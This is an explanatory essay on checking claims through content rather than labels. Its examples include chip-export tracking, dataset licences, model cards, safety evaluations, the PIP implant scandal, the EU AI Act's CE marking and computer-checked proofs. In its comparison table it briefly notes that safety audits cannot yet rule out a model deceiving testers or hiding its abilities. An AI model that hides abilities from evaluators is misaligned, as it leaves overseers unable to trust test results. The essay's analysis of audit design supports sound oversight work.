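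Nvidia has mainly objected that compulsory tracking would make foreign customers stop trusting its chips. After Chinese authorities questioned the chips' security in 2025, Nvidia replied that they contained no kill switches (hidden ways to disable them) or backdoors (hidden ways to get into them). Critics of the bill add that buyers who see American chips as surveillance devices may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

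Supporters reply that timing a message gives only a rough location and doesn't require a kill switch or access to customers' data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. This overstates Huizenga's amendment, which says only that nothing in the section directs the department to require one. That wording makes it hard to argue that Congress asked for kill switches, but it doesn't prohibit them.

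The industry also doubts that the method would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do the tracking (interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Less than three weeks later, it decided to require location checks at foreign neoclouds, which makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend.

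Nvidia's requirement still doesn't cover buyers who aren't cloud companies, so a shell company that claims to be storing its servers in a warehouse might never have to install the software.

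## What the cases share, and what content checks cost

A smuggler who relabels AI chips and a student who labels copied film reviews as MIT-licensed both exploit a checker that reads words the cheater chose. The table compares all eight kinds of check. Its cost figures are rough estimates, and several come from small experiments or assumed prices.

| Case | What the label check reads | What it misses | Best content check | Cost | Readiness | What stays unchecked |
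|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures | A signed record of origin | Pictures that a flawed camera signs as its own | Signing inside the sensor, plus a test for depth | New hardware or a paid licence | On sale in a few products | Staged scenes |
| AI-generated media | A manifest or tag | Files that lost their label or never had one | Watermark detection | Usually free, but the user has to upload the file | Works if the generator's maker cooperates | Output from generators that add no mark |
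| Dataset licences | A licence tag | Whether the uploader had the rights | Tracing every source, then legal research | For tracing, 29 cents per dataset by program or $207 by lawyer | Tracing works now | Rights that nobody recorded, data that nobody declared |
| Model cards | Filled-in sections and a signature | Wrong scores | Repeating the test, or having a chip sign the result | Minutes to hours of computing, plus up to about 11% for signing | Repeating works for open models; signing is a prototype | Whether the test suits the buyer |
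| Safety evaluations | The developer's report | Weak testing, unreported results | Outside tests without safeguards, plus access to company records | Weeks of work; perhaps $100,000 for one exercise with human experts | Tests happen by agreement; no audit can yet rule out deception | Abilities that the model hides |
| Model identity | The model's name | A substituted or altered model | Comparing or recomputing answers | Under $1 to about $480 per host | Works for open models | Closed models, unless the host cooperates |
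| Training compute | A declared total | False figures behind the total | Rerunning random parts of the training | Roughly the share of training repeated, plus storage | Possible with a willing developer | Runs that nobody declared |
| Chip exports | Shipping papers and stickers | What is in the crate and where it goes | Switching on a random sample of chips, plus timed replies | Perhaps $15,000 a visit; $2.5–12.5 million a year for timing servers | Visits happen now; timed replies are at the demonstration stage | Who uses the chips remotely |

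Access is usually a bigger obstacle to checking contents than money. The checker often needs something that only the party being checked can supply, such as a version of the model without safeguards or a full record of its training. For a developer that spends $100 million on training a model, a $100,000 exercise with outside experts would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost.

### Why some contents are easier to check

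A dataset or an openly released model is a file, so any number of people can copy it and examine it at the same time. A crate of servers is in one place, so an inspector has to go there. A past event, such as a flood or a finished training run, is even harder to check. The checker can examine only what the event left behind, such as sensor data or saved checkpoints, and needs some assurance that nobody made it up afterwards.

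A declared fact is also easier to check if it is the result of a calculation. Anyone who has the model and the X-rays can recalculate Finch's 91 per cent accuracy, but no calculation on 50,000 film reviews will show whether the newspapers gave permission to copy them. The claim that a model couldn't help a team build a weapon is somewhere in between, because it combines scores with expert judgement.

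Secrecy hinders content checks most when the thing to be checked is both valuable and easy to copy, as a frontier model's weights are. The files that would be easiest to examine are therefore often the ones their owners guard most closely. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs offer a way around this, but attestation requires trusting a chipmaker and the proofs are still slow.

Omissions are the hardest problem, and some leave more evidence than others. A large undeclared training run needs thousands of chips and megawatts of electricity, which somebody had to supply. A pirated novel used in training may leave only a faint trace in the finished model. If a company runs a safety test and doesn't report the result, the evidence may exist only in its own records and its employees' memories.

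### How many items to check

Examining everything is often too expensive, so many content checks rely on a random sample. Let *f* be the share of items that are false. One random check misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the items are false, 60 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.954). The number of checks needed for the same chance rises quickly as false items become rarer.

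| Share of items that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of items, so 60 checks work about as well on a million documents as on a thousand. This makes sampling attractive for very large collections. But suppose Fernhill's training text contains 10 million documents, including the 40,000 pirated novels. The novels make up 0.4 per cent of the documents, so 60 checks have only a 21 per cent chance of finding one. The checker would need about 750 checks.

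Sampling rarely catches a single false item. If one of 10,000 shipments contains smuggled chips, inspectors who open 60 shipments have a 0.6 per cent chance of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to open 9,500. If the smuggler never filed papers, the shipment isn't among the 10,000, so inspectors could open all of them and still miss it.

The method therefore suits offences that someone must repeat to benefit from. A host that saves money by substituting a cheaper model has to do so for many requests, and each one gives a checker a chance to notice. A developer, however, may need to hide an alarming test result only once. An auditor would be more likely to find that result by asking for the complete list of tests and interviewing the people who ran them.

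### When most alarms are false

The sampling formula assumes that a check never mistakes an honest item for a false one. Suppose each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest item. An inspector who makes 60 checks on an honest company then has a 45 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) of at least one false alarm. If she treated any alarm as proof of cheating, she would wrongly accuse almost half of the honest companies she visited.

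The problem is worse when the offence is rare. In an invented example, exporters send 100,000 chip shipments a year, and smugglers divert ten. A screening program catches 90 per cent of the diverted shipments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Diverted | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |

Fewer than one in 100 flagged shipments has actually been diverted. Sending an inspector to the buyer of every flagged shipment, at $15,000 a visit, would cost about $15 million, or $1.7 million for each diverted shipment found.

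A more sensitive program would hardly help, since it could catch at most one more diverted shipment. A second test with the same error rates would help much more if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. It would cut false alarms from about 1,000 to about 10 and still flag about eight of the diverted shipments, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. Repeating the same test may help much less, because a chip that answers slowly due to a long cable route will answer slowly the next time too.

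### Breast implants with the right paperwork

Product safety has relied on certificates for much longer than AI has, and one European scandal shows what can happen when an auditor doesn't examine the product. In the EU, a manufacturer puts the letters CE on a product to declare that it meets the legal requirements. Makers of riskier medical devices first need a certificate from a *notified body* of their choice, an inspection organisation that a member state has approved for the work.

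The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards.

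Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using an approved silicone. A German appeal court rejected her claim, partly because it considered regular announced visits sufficient when nobody suspected improper production.

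Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body. The EU court ruled in February 2017 that the law then in force imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But notified bodies had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps needed to decide whether the certificate could stand.

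This left a gap, because a body that never looks at the product is unlikely to come across such evidence. The EU had already begun to close it. EUbusiness (2013) reported that the European Commission had adopted stricter criteria for notified bodies and a recommendation on how they should audit, partly in response to the PIP scandal.

Binding rules followed in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which took effect in 2021. As adopted, it requires notified bodies to do the following for all but the lowest-risk devices:

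- audit the manufacturer at least once a year
- make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, at a time the manufacturer can't predict
- test a sample of devices during that visit, or buy samples on the market
- suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if a sample doesn't match the approved design

For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, the auditor must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities a manufacturer bought or made match the number of finished devices. If a factory sells 100,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each, it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If it has bought only 10 tonnes of the approved kind, something else must have gone into two-thirds of the implants, and the auditor can work this out without opening one. A regulator could likewise compare the number of AI chips a company has bought with the number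 in its declared data centres.

Even one visit in five years could be enough to detect cheap silicone, because a manufacturer has to use it in many implants to save money. If half the implants contained it, testing five at random would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that did.

An unannounced audit costs roughly €12,000 at a small manufacturer, where one auditor spends a day, and €49,000 at a large one, where two auditors spend two days. Across the EU, these audits cost about €126 million a year, less than 0.1% of Europe's roughly €170 billion medical technology market.

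Even so, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would limit unannounced audits to cases with a specific cause. It would also allow remote audits in place of visits and, for devices with no known safety issues, an audit every two years instead of every year. The Commission expects the whole package, which contains many other changes, to save more than €3 billion a year.

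MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, supports the proposal. It argues that notified bodies could concentrate on risky products, companies with poor records and problems found after sale. TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection bodies, calls the changes a danger to patients (*Medizinprodukte*). Both have a financial interest, since MedTech Europe represents companies that pay for audits and TÜV-Verband represents companies that sell them.

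The makers' argument is reasonable for a product whose faults quickly become obvious. It is weaker against deliberate fraud, because an auditor has no reason to make a surprise visit to a company with convincing paperwork. PIP would have been such a company, on the German appeal court's view of the facts.

### The CE mark on AI systems

The EU's AI Act extends the CE mark to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. For most of them, Article 43 leaves the assessment to the company that provides the system, with no notified body involved. The company checks its own quality procedures, reviews its own technical documents, signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements and adds the mark. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which need an outside assessment if the provider hasn't fully applied the official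 standards.

This is a lighter check than PIP faced, since TÜV Rheinland did visit the factory. National authorities can examine a system after it goes on sale, and Article 74 gives them access to its documents and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. Just as inspectors can buy product samples on the market, an authority could also open an ordinary customer account with a recruitment service, submit 1,000 pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the scores. The provider couldn't prepare a special version for the test if it didn't know which customer was the inspector.

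None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The European Commission proposes moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. A model such as Finch, which classifies X-rays, would then fall mainly under the device rules, including the reduced requirement for unannounced audits.

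### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a content check that avoids most of these difficulties. Someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The author's honesty doesn't matter, so a proof by an untrusted AI system can be checked as reliably as one by a famous professor. Finding a proof may take years, but checking it usually takes a computer minutes or hours.

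In 2012, Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem using Coq, a program similar to Lean. The theorem is a result in algebra, and its original 1963 proof filled about 250 pages. The work took about six years because the team had to spell out steps and background results that human readers take for granted.

Computer-checked proofs are easy to verify because they avoid the problems that make the eight AI cases hard. Anyone can copy the file and rerun the check, and a published proof contains no trade secrets. Omissions can also be detected, because Lean can list every assumption that the proof relies on but does not prove.

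A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its title suggests. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes this in Lean as "for every number N, there are primes p and q, both greater than N, that differ by at most 2". This version mistakenly allows p and q to be the same prime, so it follows easily from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, and a file called "Twin prime conjecture" would prove only what Euclid had already shown.

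A title can also be broader than the theorem it describes, even when the theorem is correct. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians ask whether their solutions can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite. Suppose one file proves that this can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid, and another proves it for a fluid with no outside force. These are different theorems, but the title "Navier–Stokes equations can blow up" would fit both. Someone has to read a few lines of definitions to find out which theorem a file proves, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

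The kernel also doesn't check who deserves credit, so the proof will pass even if the author took the main idea from a colleague's notes.

### How a certificate becomes a label

Unlike a proof file, which contains all the evidence for its conclusion, most certificates contain only the conclusion. In the PIP case, the auditor read the company's procedures and issued a certificate, which PIP used to put a CE mark on its implants. A surgeon who saw the mark could reasonably assume that somebody had tested the silicone, but everyone was relying on someone else's check, and none of the checks included opening an implant.

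The same thing can happen even after a genuine content check. An outside laboratory tests an AI model thoroughly and certifies it. The developer then updates the model and keeps the certificate on its website. A bank sees the certificate and approves the model, and the bank's customers rely on the bank. To prevent this, a certificate needs to include enough detail for a later reader to see what it covers:

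- a hash or serial number that identifies the exact thing tested
- what the tester examined, and what it took on trust
- who chose the sample
- a date or event, such as an update to the model, after which the certificate no longer applies

A certificate can also provide very little information about a product because the certifier mostly read declarations, as in C2PA's conformance programme. Medical device law allows a similar shortcut, in which a notified body normally has to assume that a quality system meets the legal requirements if it follows the official standards. This saves much repeated work, but any gap in a standard affects every company that follows it.

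Sharing one check among many users is efficient, but they all share its mistakes. Suppose 500 hospitals rely on a single review of a program that measures the accuracy of medical AI, and the reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. If the program has such a fault, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 500 hospitals will use it anyway. Paying for 500 separate reviews would be wasteful, but a second independent review would reduce the chance of missing the fault to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent for only twice the price. The two reviewers would have to work separately, because a second reviewer who mainly reads the first one's report adds little.

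### Signed statements and liability

A signed declaration can be useful even if nobody discovers a lie until years later, because the signer can't easily disown it. It lets a customer who can't test a product pass some of the risk back to the seller. The declaration has to be specific for this to work, like Fernhill's "This model was trained only on licensed text", which can turn out to be false. A statement like "We take copyright seriously" would be very hard to disprove.

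The PIP case shows that a company may have no money left when the truth comes out. Patients therefore turned to the certifier. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, written before the EU court's ruling, reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it. All the German courts that had considered such claims by then had rejected them.

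The German appeal court in Schmitt's case reasoned that certification served only to meet the conditions for selling a product, and that the certifier's liability to patients could otherwise grow without limit. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed about the purpose and held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices (*Judgment in Case C-219/15*, press release, 2017). But it left it to each country's law when a body that fails in its duties must compensate them.

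The appeal court was understandably worried about the size of the liability. If 10,000 patients each won €40,000, the certifier would owe €400 million, thousands of times the price of an audit. Insurance can spread such a loss, and EU law already required notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state took on the liability. An insurer that might have to pay €400 million also has good reason to check whether anyone has tested the silicone. Lawmakers could likewise require AI developers and their assessors to insure the statements they sign.

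Liability also depends on evidence surviving until trial. A developer that signs a safety claim could be required to keep an exact copy of the model, the test questions and the results, and to include their hashes in the signed statement. For a model of 810 gigabytes, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, ten years of storage would cost about $2,000 at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month. A court-appointed expert could then rerun the tests on the same model, even long after the developer had stopped selling it.
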